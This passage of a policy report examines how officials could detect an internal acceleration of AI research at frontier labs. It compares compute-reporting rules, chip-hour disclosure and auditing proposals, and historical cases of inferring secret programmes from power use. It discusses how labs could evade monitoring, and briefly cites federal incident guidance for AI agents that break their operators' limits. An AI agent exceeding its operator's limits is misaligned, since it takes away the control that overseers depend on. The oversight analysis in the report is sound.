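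The administration has relied mainly on voluntary commitments. After a dispute over the safeguards on an Anthropic model in June, it set up a voluntary review of powerful models before their release, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). The review would not cover a lab's best model if the lab kept it for its own researchers. In late September, six companies signed an accord promising "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

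The accord's auditor will probably need the agents' logs to check whether models are reaching systems they shouldn't, and those logs also show how many agents are working. But the auditor's stated job is to monitor model safety, and the published terms don't include passing figures on compute or the pace of research to officials.

### The rules side by side

The last column covers the case where the lab uses only chips it already has. The Illinois row is inferred from California's law, which the Illinois law resembles.

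| Rule | Trigger | Content | Frequency | Recipient | Internal use | Would acceleration show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal, 2024 (never in force) | Training run above 10^26 operations, or cluster above 10^20 per second | Training and cluster plans, security, safety tests | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Not named | No, unless BIS asked about research agents |
| EU AI Act | Model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notification, technical documents, serious incidents | Once per model, then on request or after an incident | European Commission | Disputed, if the model never reaches the market | No, unless the Commission asked |
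| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Safety plans, summaries of internal-use risk, incidents | Every three months or on the developer's schedule; incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services; some documents public | Yes | Only if the lab treats it as a catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Model above 10^26; large developers | Safety plans, incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | State office; some documents public | Yes | As in California |
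| Illinois SB 315 | Probably similar to California | Probably similar | Probably similar | State officials | Probably | Probably as in California |
| Federal incident guidance, October 2026 | Agent breaks its operator's limits | Description of the incident, causes, repairs | After each incident; voluntary | NIST, NSA and the cybersecurity agency | Yes, in training and testing | No, though incidents might rise |
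| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Models that Commerce designates by capability | Dangerous abilities, breaches, evidence of autonomous AI development | Within seven days of discovery | Commerce Department, then Congress in serious cases | Not limited to released models | Possibly, if a model works autonomously |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Internal controls and outside audits | Voluntary, with first deadlines from December 2026 | Company boards | Yes | Only if auditors look for it and pass it on |

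### The case for compute thresholds

Lawmakers keep using compute thresholds, despite how much they miss, partly because compute is easy to measure. A company can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the hours they ran. Two engineers doing this calculation will get roughly the same answer, but they might disagree about whether a model is "dangerous" or research has "accelerated".

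A threshold can also apply before training begins, because a lab has to reserve chips in advance and so knows roughly how many operations the run will take. It can test for a dangerous ability only once there is a model to test. The 2024 proposal took advantage of the early estimate by asking for plans six months ahead, which would have given officials useful notice of an acceleration that needed a large new cluster.

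Reporting would have taken companies little time. BIS estimated that its rule would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It thought at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, so if all 15 had reported, they would have spent an average of about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. Companies below the thresholds would have had nothing to file.

### What a threshold misses

Reporting rules based on the size of training runs miss inference and most experiments, the parts of a lab's work that an internal acceleration would change most. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 operations would cover the thousand small experiments described above, but an official would then have a thousand notices to read. The rules would still miss the research agents, because their work is inference, which a training threshold doesn't count.

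What a lab must report also depends on how the rules count computing. Suppose a lab trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 operations and then improves it with another 0.5 × 10^26. California adds the two, so the model is above the 10^26 threshold. The 2024 proposal counted later training as training but didn't say whether to add it to the first run, so a lab could have argued that it had done two separate runs, each below the threshold. A lab could also have kept chips out of its cluster reports by spreading them over several smaller sites. That would slow a large training run, but research agents don't need to be in one building.

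Better algorithms gradually make any fixed compute threshold less useful. If efficiency triples each year, a model that once needed 10^26 operations needs about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. It would then be far below the American threshold and about to drop below the European one. During an internal acceleration, efficiency would rise faster, so the thresholds would lose their value when officials most needed them.

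Defenders reply that officials can update the threshold. BIS expected to do so, and California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year from January 2027. The leading labs have also kept making their largest runs bigger, so they remain above the threshold even as smaller companies fall below it. Both replies are reasonable for deciding which companies a law should cover, but they don't help officials see what a covered company is doing with its chips.

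Another reply is to base the trigger on spending or revenue. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed safety reviews for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million from AI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million rents about 5,700 chips for a year. A lab can't avoid an annual spending threshold by splitting its training into smaller runs, and better algorithms don't bring it below the threshold unless it also spends less. But the spending measure also leaves out inference, and every frontier lab is well above the threshold, so it would not distinguish Lab A from Lab B.

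Late reporting is the hardest problem to fix with a better threshold. Advance plans give early notice of new clusters, but a lab can reassign existing chips in an afternoon without filing a plan. More frequent reports would help only if they included the relevant figure.

The best reply from defenders of compute thresholds is that a threshold only needs to identify which companies to question, and the law can then require them to report on anything. SB 53 partly works this way already, since it uses training compute to decide which companies must report and then requires a summary that covers internal use. Adding the chip-hours used by research agents to that summary would burden only a handful of companies, all of which presumably track their chips closely because chips are their largest expense.

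Reports on training compute would also help officials rule out the most ordinary explanation for faster progress, which is faster growth in training compute. METR needed access to Anthropic's records before it could be confident that this had not caused the acceleration. Suppose a lab reports two models trained six months apart with the same number of operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the second model should perform about as well as the first would have with 1.7 times the compute. If tests instead suggest five times, the lab's methods have improved much faster than usual. An official could do this calculation from a compute report and test results, but only for models that the lab has let someone test.

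## How to ask a lab for its compute use and check the answer

Purchases, permits and power bills show roughly how many chips a lab has, but outsiders have to ask the lab what it uses them for. The wording of the question matters, because a lab that moves chips from a training run to research agents can truthfully answer that it uses as much compute for research as before.

### Two figures to ask for

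Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research, two of which measure how a lab uses its compute and research money. One, the distribution of compute use, is the share that goes to each stage of training, to evaluation, to experiments, to internal inference and to customers. If agents are taking over research, internal inference should grow relative to customer use. Comparing the two helps because a lab that simply doubles in size will double both, leaving the ratio unchanged.

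The other metric is the capital share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for R&D / total R&D spending × 100

Total spending includes staff, compute and everything else. As AI systems take over work that people used to do, a larger share of the money should go to chips. Companies could calculate this easily, because they already track research spending for budgets and taxes.

The table applies both metrics to the hypothetical lab, assuming that half of the 20,000 chips came from customers and half from the postponed training run. Each chip costs $2 an hour, or $17,520 a year, and the lab spends another $340 million a year on researchers and other research costs.

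| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | 30,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips for experiments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chips for research agents | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Chips for customers | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| Idle chips | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Agent chips per 100 customer chips | 10 | 63 |
| Research share of all chips | 45% | 55% |
| Capital share of research spending | 70% | 74% |

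The ratio of agent chips to customer chips rose sixfold, while the capital share rose only from 70% to 74%. Before the move, research compute cost $788 million a year out of a total of $1.13 billion. Afterwards, it cost $964 million out of $1.30 billion. A 30% rise in chip rents, like the one in early 2026, would have raised the share to 75% even if no chips had been reassigned. If all 20,000 chips had come from the training run, the share would have stayed at 70%.

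Chan and colleagues add that larger training runs and wasteful use of compute also raise the capital share. The share is probably more useful over years than over months as a sign of whether a lab is replacing its researchers.

The ratio of internal to customer use is a better warning sign, but it can also rise for innocent reasons. If a new model cut the number of chips needed to serve the same customers by 40%, from 50,000 to 30,000, the ratio would rise from 10 to 17 with no new agents. Weak sales would raise it too. The ratio would miss an increase in research that came from more efficient agents, because they would do the extra work on the same chips.

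Labs may also define the categories differently. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, and producing them is technically inference. Chan and colleagues' categories would most naturally put rollouts under training, but *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) counts them as internal inference. If 10,000 of the hypothetical lab's training chips were producing rollouts, it could truthfully report either 5,000 or 15,000 chips for internal inference before the move. An official should ask for separate figures for rollouts and research agents, and insist on the same definitions in every report.

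### What the figures can miss

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 14 metrics lag because they measure automation that has already happened. By the time a trend looks worrying, officials may have little time to act. The compute split probably lags less than most, since agents need chips before they can produce results. A lab may reassign chips weeks or months before it has a better model.

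Another problem is that progress may not rise in step with automation. Suppose a project used to take 20 days, and agents now do 19 days of that work a hundred times faster. The project now takes 1.19 days, including one full day in which a person decides what to try. If agents take over that last day's work at the same speed, the project takes 0.2 days, about a sixth as long. An observer could easily take this for a minor change, because the automated share of the original work rises only from 95% to 100%.

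Two other metrics on the list would help an official interpret the compute split. One is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given test score, preferably measured for running models as well as training them. It could help them judge whether agents with five times as many chips are doing five times as much work or fifteen. The other is a list of what AI systems may do without human approval, such as starting a training run. A lab that drops an approval step may be about to go faster, although written permissions don't always match what staff do.

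Bodkin and colleagues object that no one can tell from metrics like these what value would be too high. They cite a recent survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. This is a serious objection to a rule that would halt research automatically at a certain figure, but it matters less if a sudden jump only requires an official to start asking questions.

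### Logging every chip-hour

Dean and Larsen have one of the most detailed plans for finding out how labs split their compute, published through the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Their main aim is to slow AI development by getting labs to shift compute away from research that makes models more capable and towards serving customers and safety research. The plan begins with disclosure because nobody could enforce such a shift without knowing the current split.

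First, the lab logs every job its chips run. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs also list the code and datasets. Entries for inference also record the model, the amount of text processed and the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids storing the transcript.

Next, the lab converts the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100 equivalents, and classifies the jobs using both AI and human judgement. It mainly separates capabilities research, which includes anything that helps make models more capable, from other research. The lab also estimates how many chips were switched off or idle.

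The lab then publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, conversion ratios and an error estimate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as non-capabilities research. Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial filings. Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure.

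In their invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of a lab's compute and serving customers takes 19%. Safeguards against misuse and other research take 4% each, and 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers whose conversations the lab later uses for training, which brings the capabilities total to 66%. In a second version, after the lab has slowed down, that total is 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

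These categories are more useful for limiting research than for detecting an acceleration. Training, experiments and the agents that support them all count as capabilities research. The hypothetical lab's published share for that category would rise from 45% to 55%, but an observer couldn't tell which of the three had grown. If all 20,000 chips had come from the training run, the published split wouldn't change.

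The lab's log would contain the missing figure, because it lists internal inference as a separate type of job. It also links agents to the research jobs they start, so an official could calculate what share of experiments agents had started on their own. That share is a more direct measure of research automation than any count of chips. The plan would serve as a warning system if the lab also had to report that share and the chip-hours its research agents used.

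Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think it is better to count some harmless work as capabilities research than to leave out work that speeds up progress, because a narrow definition would invite companies to relabel their work. Counting everything a lab does would be the simplest definition and very hard to cheat, but the figure would be 100% every fortnight and reveal nothing about automation. Reporting the types of job within the broad category would avoid having to choose between a broad and a narrow definition.

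The plan would provide information much faster than existing reports do. If a lab moved chips on 1 July, the first disclosure would cover the period to 14 July and appear once the lab and its auditor had prepared it. Under the rule the US proposed in 2024, an official would have had to ask for the same information and could have waited until mid-November to get it.

### Checking the total and the split

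Lifland (2026) says in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to check that the compute the auditor can see is doing what the lab claims, and that the lab isn't using other compute the auditor can't see.

Outside signals are most useful for the second check. An auditor can compare the log with cloud invoices, chip deliveries and the power capacity of each site. A lab with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If its log accounts for only 31.9 million, including idle time, the missing 1.7 million equal about 5,000 chips running continuously, as many as the hypothetical lab's agents had at the start of the year. An auditor can learn little about how a lab uses its compute from chip orders and satellite images, but they make it harder for the lab to leave a whole data centre out of the log.

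An auditor can also check the customer share independently by adding up the text that the lab charged for and estimating how many chips it would take to produce. If the lab claims 50,000 chips for customers but the billed text would need only 35,000, the lab has to explain the other 15,000. Free users would complicate the estimate because they aren't billed.

Research is harder to check, so the plan uses a random sample of projects, weighted by the compute they use. Suppose the lab has misclassified a capabilities project as non-capabilities, and the project uses 10% of that category's compute. The chance that it appears at least once in 30 independent draws is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. For a project that uses 1%, the chance is 26% in a single report, but it exceeds 99.9% over a year of fortnightly reports if the project continues. Someone still has to recognise from the description that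 the project is in the wrong category.

Knowing what an experiment was for may be getting harder even for the lab's own staff. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. If agents design an experiment and no person understands it, the person responsible can't reliably tell an auditor what it was for. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which an auditor picks a piece of research and the people who directed it must explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the lab stops that work until they can. The audits are meant to keep people in control of research, but they would also test whether staff understand the work well enough to label it accurately in a compute log.

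Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version of their plan is robust enough, because a lab under pressure could game it. They estimate that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if the lab tried hard to mislead the auditor, but the whole system is still only a proposal. In a copy posted a day after the original, Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote that they had published quickly and were "not very confident in any given detail".

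If the figure is right and means 6% of all the lab's compute, it amounts to 6,000 chips at the hypothetical lab. The auditor would almost certainly notice 20,000 chips moving to research agents, provided the disclosure listed agents separately. The published share for capabilities research would be less reliable. With an error of up to 6 percentage points either way, true shares of 45% and 55% could both be published as 50%. At a lab with 5 gigawatts, 6% is 300 megawatts, as much power as xAI's whole Colossus site drew in March 2025.

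The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) also says that outsiders can verify a developer's costs and compute. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as the fraction of compute used for training rather than inference, would not be enough. It covers agreements between rivals such as the US and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

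A domestic auditor has an easier task, because courts can punish a company that lies to the auditor and employees can report what they know. But the share of compute used for training is still a poor figure to request, because serving customers and running research agents both count as inference.

### What the other proposals would reveal

In 2026, several groups proposed new disclosures about automated AI research, but few asked for compute figures as directly as Dean and Larsen did.

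| Proposal | What labs would disclose | Who would receive it | Compute use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, March | Metrics of automation, progress and oversight | Governments, confidentially, for the most sensitive figures | Yes, both metrics |
| RAND, October | Three figures that it identifies as missing | RAND notes that hardware vendors don't get them | Yes, for experiments that AI directs |
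| Americans for Responsible Innovation, October | How firms use AI to develop new models | Federal government | Unclear |
| Institute for Progress | Science of AI, automation, risk management and model behaviour | Mostly the public | Not a category of its own |
| AI Futures Project, November | The full compute split | Auditors and preferably the public | Yes, it is the core of the plan |
| Amodei, November | Risk assessments, and access for testers, auditors and evaluators | Depends on the legislation | Not named in the five principles |

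Sarma and colleagues at RAND list three missing figures: the share of research that AI does, the compute for experiments it directs, and how much of each model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. The third, which is the most ambitious, would distinguish agents that only carry out researchers' plans from agents that drive progress themselves. But a lab would struggle to calculate it because researchers and agents often develop an idea together, and an auditor would have even less information.

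*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the US government a closer view of AI's role in building new models. Whether the framework would expose a shift like the hypothetical lab's depends on what kind of answer it would accept, since a lab could describe its research agents at length without saying how many chips they use.

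The Institute for Progress, a think tank, prefers openness to confidential reports. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues list five kinds of information that labs should share. Compute use would fit best under one of these, a company's progress towards automating its research. But they recommend requiring public disclosure by law only for risk management, and would leave the sharing of automation figures voluntary. They also favour having labs respond to severe risk by moving resources away from the most dangerous research. Officials couldn't confirm such a move without knowing how a lab divides its compute, so this response would seem to require more than voluntary disclosure.

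Fist and colleagues also describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July that would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. As with California's similar requirement, a lab could comply without giving a compute figure.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation in November. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. Speed limits would stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, and the fifth principle is to control the pace of the whole frontier. To enforce a speed limit, officials would need to measure speed. They could measure the compute that research agents use, which is easier to count than ideas or discoveries. But a limit on compute could work badly, because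 a lab that made its agents twice as efficient could double their work without exceeding the limit.

### What labs have provided so far

The leading labs already publish some of the figures that these proposals ask for. Bodkin and colleagues list what two of them have reported. Anthropic has reported on its staff's productivity, AI's role in development, its ability to oversee agents and intervene in what they do, and the resources used. OpenAI has reported on productivity, the pace of experiments, how researchers use coding agents, and how often people have to step in. Neither company has said at what level of any of these metrics it would limit its research.

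Companies choose which voluntary figures to publish and when. OpenAI mentioned in a launch post that the share of its research compute used for coding inference had risen a hundredfold, and it could leave an alarming figure out of the next post. Observers might notice if a company stopped publishing a regular figure, but so far companies have published these figures too irregularly for a missing one to mean much.

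Embedded evaluators could avoid this problem. In September Amodei called for outside experts to work inside companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. An embedded evaluator might be able to look at the system that assigns jobs to chips instead of waiting for a summary. Evaluators can also ask follow-up questions, such as why a team's agents used three times as much compute in May as in April.

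METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that such access works. With that access, METR could rule out a cause of the acceleration that no outside signal had excluded. But the study took 11 weeks, and Anthropic redacted most of the strongest evidence. An official who needed to act within days would want the evaluators to be allowed to report directly to the government, without waiting for the company to edit a public version.

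Few organisations have both the skills and the reputation for this work. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust". If most labs depend on one group of evaluators, that group's mistakes will affect the whole industry, and it may hesitate to criticise a lab for fear of losing access. Several competing evaluators, paid by someone other than the labs, would reduce both problems.

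The audits that labs agree to can also vary widely in depth. Bodkin and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, from limited to very high. At the second level and above, auditors get deep access for months and can interview staff. Bodkin and colleagues also describe a voluntary standard for outside evaluators that covers access to systems, data and documents but doesn't require access to the development process or the people involved. An evaluator could meet that standard without learning how a lab divides its chips.

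The external auditor that six companies promised to hire under the White House accord could therefore learn a great deal or almost nothing about compute, depending on its contract. Adding up the chip-hours in the agents' logs would take little extra work, but the contract would have to require the auditor to do it and allow the auditor to give the total to an official. Those two terms would be easiest to add before the companies sign.

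### Secrecy, cost and trust

The labs' strongest objection is that the figures are trade secrets. Chan and colleagues rate the compute split as highly sensitive because it reveals how much compute a lab has compared with its rivals and how productive its research is. They note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing the compute for their main training runs in 2024. They rate the capital share as only moderately sensitive, but it is also less informative.

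Anyone can already calculate from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 66% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving customers. A percentage also reveals less than a total. The share that goes to research agents is more sensitive, because rivals could use it to judge whether agents should get more chips than training runs. A rival that learned of another lab's success might move its own chips in response, and publication would then speed up the race it was meant to restrain.

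Fist and colleagues think concerns about commercial secrecy are manageable. They believe most frontier companies, including those in China, probably already know the industry's general technical figures, and that the public has an exceptional interest in how far each company has automated its research. They make an exception for details of recent breakthroughs. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but not essential, as long as an auditor verifies the figures. An early warning depends on an official getting the number quickly. The public could see it some months later, when it would be less useful to rivals.

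Chan and colleagues suggest combining the figures for the whole industry as a compromise. This would protect each company, but it would also hide a sudden shift at one lab, which is what an observer is looking for. If five labs of equal size reported together and one of them moved 20% of its chips to research agents, the combined share of chips used for research agents would rise by four percentage points. Gradual growth at all five labs could produce the same rise.

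Reporting compute use should cost little compared with what the labs spend on chips, because they already track their compute closely and the additional work is mostly classification and auditing. If an audit cost $10 million a quarter, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add about 0.1% to the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Security may be a bigger concern than money. A log that links every job to its code, data and purpose would be valuable to spies, and each additional person with access makes a leak more likely. An official needs only a few totals that an auditor has checked against the log.

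Self-reporting remains the hardest problem. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear that the government will intervene. A company selling shares is tempted to overstate it, because investors may pay more if research appears to be speeding up. Dean and Larsen expect that legal liability would make a chief executive and board check the figures carefully before signing them, but recognise that executives could lie or employees could hide something from them.

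One advantage of a chip-hour log over a duty to report an acceleration is that the log doesn't depend on managers noticing the acceleration, which they may fail to do. The hypothetical lab's log would show 25,000 chips running research agents in June even if nobody there had realised that the pace of progress had doubled.

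## How well resource signals have exposed hidden programmes before

Outsiders have tried before to work out what a secret programme was doing from the resources it used. In a few cases the facts later became public, so we can check how accurate their conclusions were.

### Power, silver and workers at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the United States enriched uranium for its first atomic bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The bomb needed uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it took a great deal of electricity. The Army bought about 60,000 acres at Oak Ridge in 1942, according to the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. The plants and the workers' housing cost about $1.32 billion, 60% of the bomb project's budget, according to HowStuffWorks' *Oak Ridge, Tennessee*. Planners first expected a town of 13,000 people, but by summer 1943 they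 expected at least 40,000, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the project more than 12,000 tonnes of silver for magnet coils.

Kenneth Nichols, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan District, later wrote that Oak Ridge had used one-seventh of the country's electricity. In *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, Reed checked this claim against the records. Oak Ridge used about 200 million kilowatt-hours in August 1945, its peak month, while the country generated about 22,700 million in an average month. That is 0.9%, so Nichols's figure was 16 times too high. Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of the electricity of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplied the site. Oak Ridge's full capacity of 310 megawatts was 12% of the TVA's. xAI's Colossus drew about 310 megawatts in March 2025.

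Oak Ridge's electricity demand would have been easy to miss in national statistics, but not at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplied its power. Even at the TVA, the demand could be explained by ordinary war production, since factories across the country were producing as much as they could. The TVA's capacity grew by about 1,000 megawatts between November 1942 and August 1945, more than three times what Oak Ridge could draw.

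Most workers at one of the plants also had little idea of the project's purpose, according to the K-25 History Center's *Life in Happy Valley*. Managers told people only what their jobs required. Gladys Owens, who had adjusted the controls of the machines that separated the uranium, returned in 2004 and told Smith, a historian of the site, "I never did know what I was doing". Hardly anyone outside the project knew how much electricity it took to enrich a bomb's worth of uranium, so they could have learned little from even an accurate meter reading.

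Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs told Moscow about the Manhattan Project, and the public learned of it after the bombing of Hiroshima. But one outsider, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, inferred its existence from public evidence. In 1942 he noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He knew the field well enough to find this odd, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

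### Reading Soviet uranium output from power lines

After the war American analysts tried to follow the Soviet programme in the same way. Lowenhaupt's *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* describes an early lead. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from a plant in East Germany reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of calcium metal a day and was sending it to the Soviet Union. He thought that calcium slowed down a process in making atomic explosive, but it was actually used to turn uranium compounds into metal.

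According to the CIA, the Americans immediately asked for a baseline, including which ordinary German industries used calcium and how much. The calcium tip was good evidence that the Soviets were making uranium metal, but it didn't show when they would have a bomb. American analysts had estimated that October, the CIA says, that a Soviet bomb would come between 1950 and 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

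By the late 1950s the main question was how much uranium-235 the Soviets were making. They used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Output is proportional to electricity use, so the CIA set out to measure the electricity. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Charles Reeves, who had once controlled power flows for Boston Edison, measured it for the plants in the Urals.

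In August 1958 Reeves found a photograph in a Soviet magazine of the Urals grid's control room, with a diagram of the region's power stations and transmission lines on the wall. The censor had covered the names and meters, but Reeves recognised a hydroelectric station near Perm because a trade journal had printed the layout of its lines. He then followed the lines to other stations. British engineers had visited two of these in 1957 and counted five generators at one and eight at the other, which matched the diagram.

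The remaining puzzle was a power line that, according to a Soviet anniversary book, had 102 miles in service between a northern power station and Sverdlovsk. Reeves found that the point 102 miles along the railway from the station was Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site of the diffusion plant. By his own count, he used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports by visiting delegations, 11 by returned prisoners of war and about 25 photographs.

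In April 1959 Reeves estimated that Verkh-Neyvinsk drew 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15%. In July a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and analysts concluded that his estimate was about 10% too high, which puts the true figure near 910. The check was largely independent of his method, though it was not a Soviet meter reading. His 15% margin of error was narrower than the factor of 1.4 that Epoch AI allows for its estimates of computing power capacity at AI data centres.

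He also had to separate the atomic plants' demand from everything else on the grid. Large substations with no city nearby made this easier, but doubts remained. In July 1961 the National Photographic Interpretation Center (1961) was still answering a request to look for new industries in the Urals that might explain the load.

### From megawatts to uranium

To calculate the plant's output, analysts needed to know how efficiently it used power as well as how much it drew. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and a typical Western diffusion plant needed about 2,500 kilowatt-hours for each. At that rate, a plant drawing 910 megawatts all year would use 8.0 billion kilowatt-hours and produce 3.2 million SWU.

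The Soviet plant was much less efficient. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) estimates its capacity at about 0.9 million SWU a year at the end of 1957 and 1.8 million in 1962. An analyst who knew exactly how much power the plant used but assumed Western efficiency would therefore have overestimated its output by a factor of 1.8 to 3.5. The U-2 photographs were hard to interpret because the Soviets had designed their own plants instead of copying American ones. Experts took months to work out what the pictures showed, according to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*.

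In practice the analysts did better than that. One American estimate, summarised in *The Soviet Nuclear Program* (2023), put total Soviet production by mid-1961 at the equivalent of 76 tonnes of weapon-grade uranium-235. If each plant grew steadily between the dates Podvig gives, the real total was about 60 tonnes, so the estimate was roughly a quarter too high. The same document forecast 285 tonnes by mid-1966, when the real total would have been nearer 180. These comparisons are rough because Podvig's capacity figures are partly estimates too.

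Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that by 1965 American intelligence had found every Soviet plant that made bomb material and knew fairly accurately how much power the diffusion plants used. But analysts were still very unsure of the diffusion plants' efficiency, which depended on what was happening inside the buildings.

### The centrifuges nobody saw

The same analysts missed the most important change in the Soviet programme. A gas centrifuge separates uranium by spinning it, and a modern one needs about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a fiftieth of what diffusion needs. The Soviets started a pilot centrifuge plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk in 1957. Bukharin says they had finished a full industrial plant by 1964, while Podvig says it started up in stages from 1964 to 1966. Podvig estimates that the full plant raised the site's capacity by about 40%, or 0.72 million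 SWU a year.

That would take only about 4 megawatts at the modern rate. Early centrifuges were less efficient, but even at four times that rate they would have drawn about 16 megawatts. Reeves' margin of error for the site was 150 megawatts, so his method could not have detected them.

American officials had known of the danger from centrifuges since late 1959 and early 1960, according to the National Security Archive. A declassified study published by the National Security Archive (2022) warned that a small centrifuge plant would need only about 3 megawatts of power and would be hard to detect, especially in an industrial country. Yet in 1964 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, concluded that the size of the Soviet diffusion plants made significant centrifuge production unlikely. A top-secret document of September 1969, summarised in *Soviet Nuclear Program*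 (2023), still treated Soviet centrifuge work as speculative.

The diffusion plants misled observers because they kept running while the centrifuges started up beside them. The Soviets encouraged the mistake. Bukharin recounts that when an Austrian engineer who had worked on their centrifuges went home and patented the design, Soviet managers chose not to object because a protest would have shown that they were using it.

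### DeepSeek's two numbers

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, surprised investors in January 2025 with a model that seemed to need far fewer chips than its American rivals. In late December 2024, the lab had said in its technical report on DeepSeek-V3 that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made to comply with American export rules. At $2 an hour, that came to $5.6 million. The lab said this figure left out earlier research and experiments.

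On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, wiping out nearly $600 billion of its market value.

Outside estimates of DeepSeek's resources were much larger. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, many of them the less powerful H20, and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek did not confirm these estimates. The smaller figures cover a single training run and the larger ones cover the whole company, so they do not necessarily conflict. A fleet of 50,000 chips equal to H800s could have supplied all the chip-hours for that run in a little over two days. Neither set of figures can be used to check the other.

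The run would also have been very hard to spot from outside. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, it drew about 3 megawatts, as much as the small centrifuge plant in the declassified study. Training the model, which had 37 billion parameters active at a time, on 14.8 trillion units of text took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's reporting threshold and a thirtieth of the one the US proposed in 2024.

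The $5.6 million figure had been public for a month, so missing data does not explain investors' surprise. Many seem to have assumed that a model of this quality needed a certain number of chips, and R1 made them doubt it. Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was about what one should expect from the steady fall in training costs. If he was right, someone who tracked efficiency would have been less surprised than someone who tracked chips. Nvidia's sales kept growing afterwards, so those who took R1 as a sign that labs would need fewer chips were at best premature.

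### OpenAI's reasoning models

The closest precedent for software-only acceleration is the reinforcement learning method OpenAI used to train o1, a reasoning model released in preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

The press had been reporting on the work for ten months. In November 2023 Reuters described a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve maths problems at the level of schoolchildren. In July 2024 it reported on a reasoning project called Strawberry. Both reports relied on people who knew about the work, and the second also drew on an internal document. An attentive reader could have seen signs of it even earlier in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a May 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers on rewarding a model for each correct step of its reasoning.

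No known resource signal came before those leaks. OpenAI's power capacity tripled during 2024, but it was also serving more customers and training GPT-4.5, and either could account for much of the growth. Outsiders could not have told which chips were being used for reasoning research.

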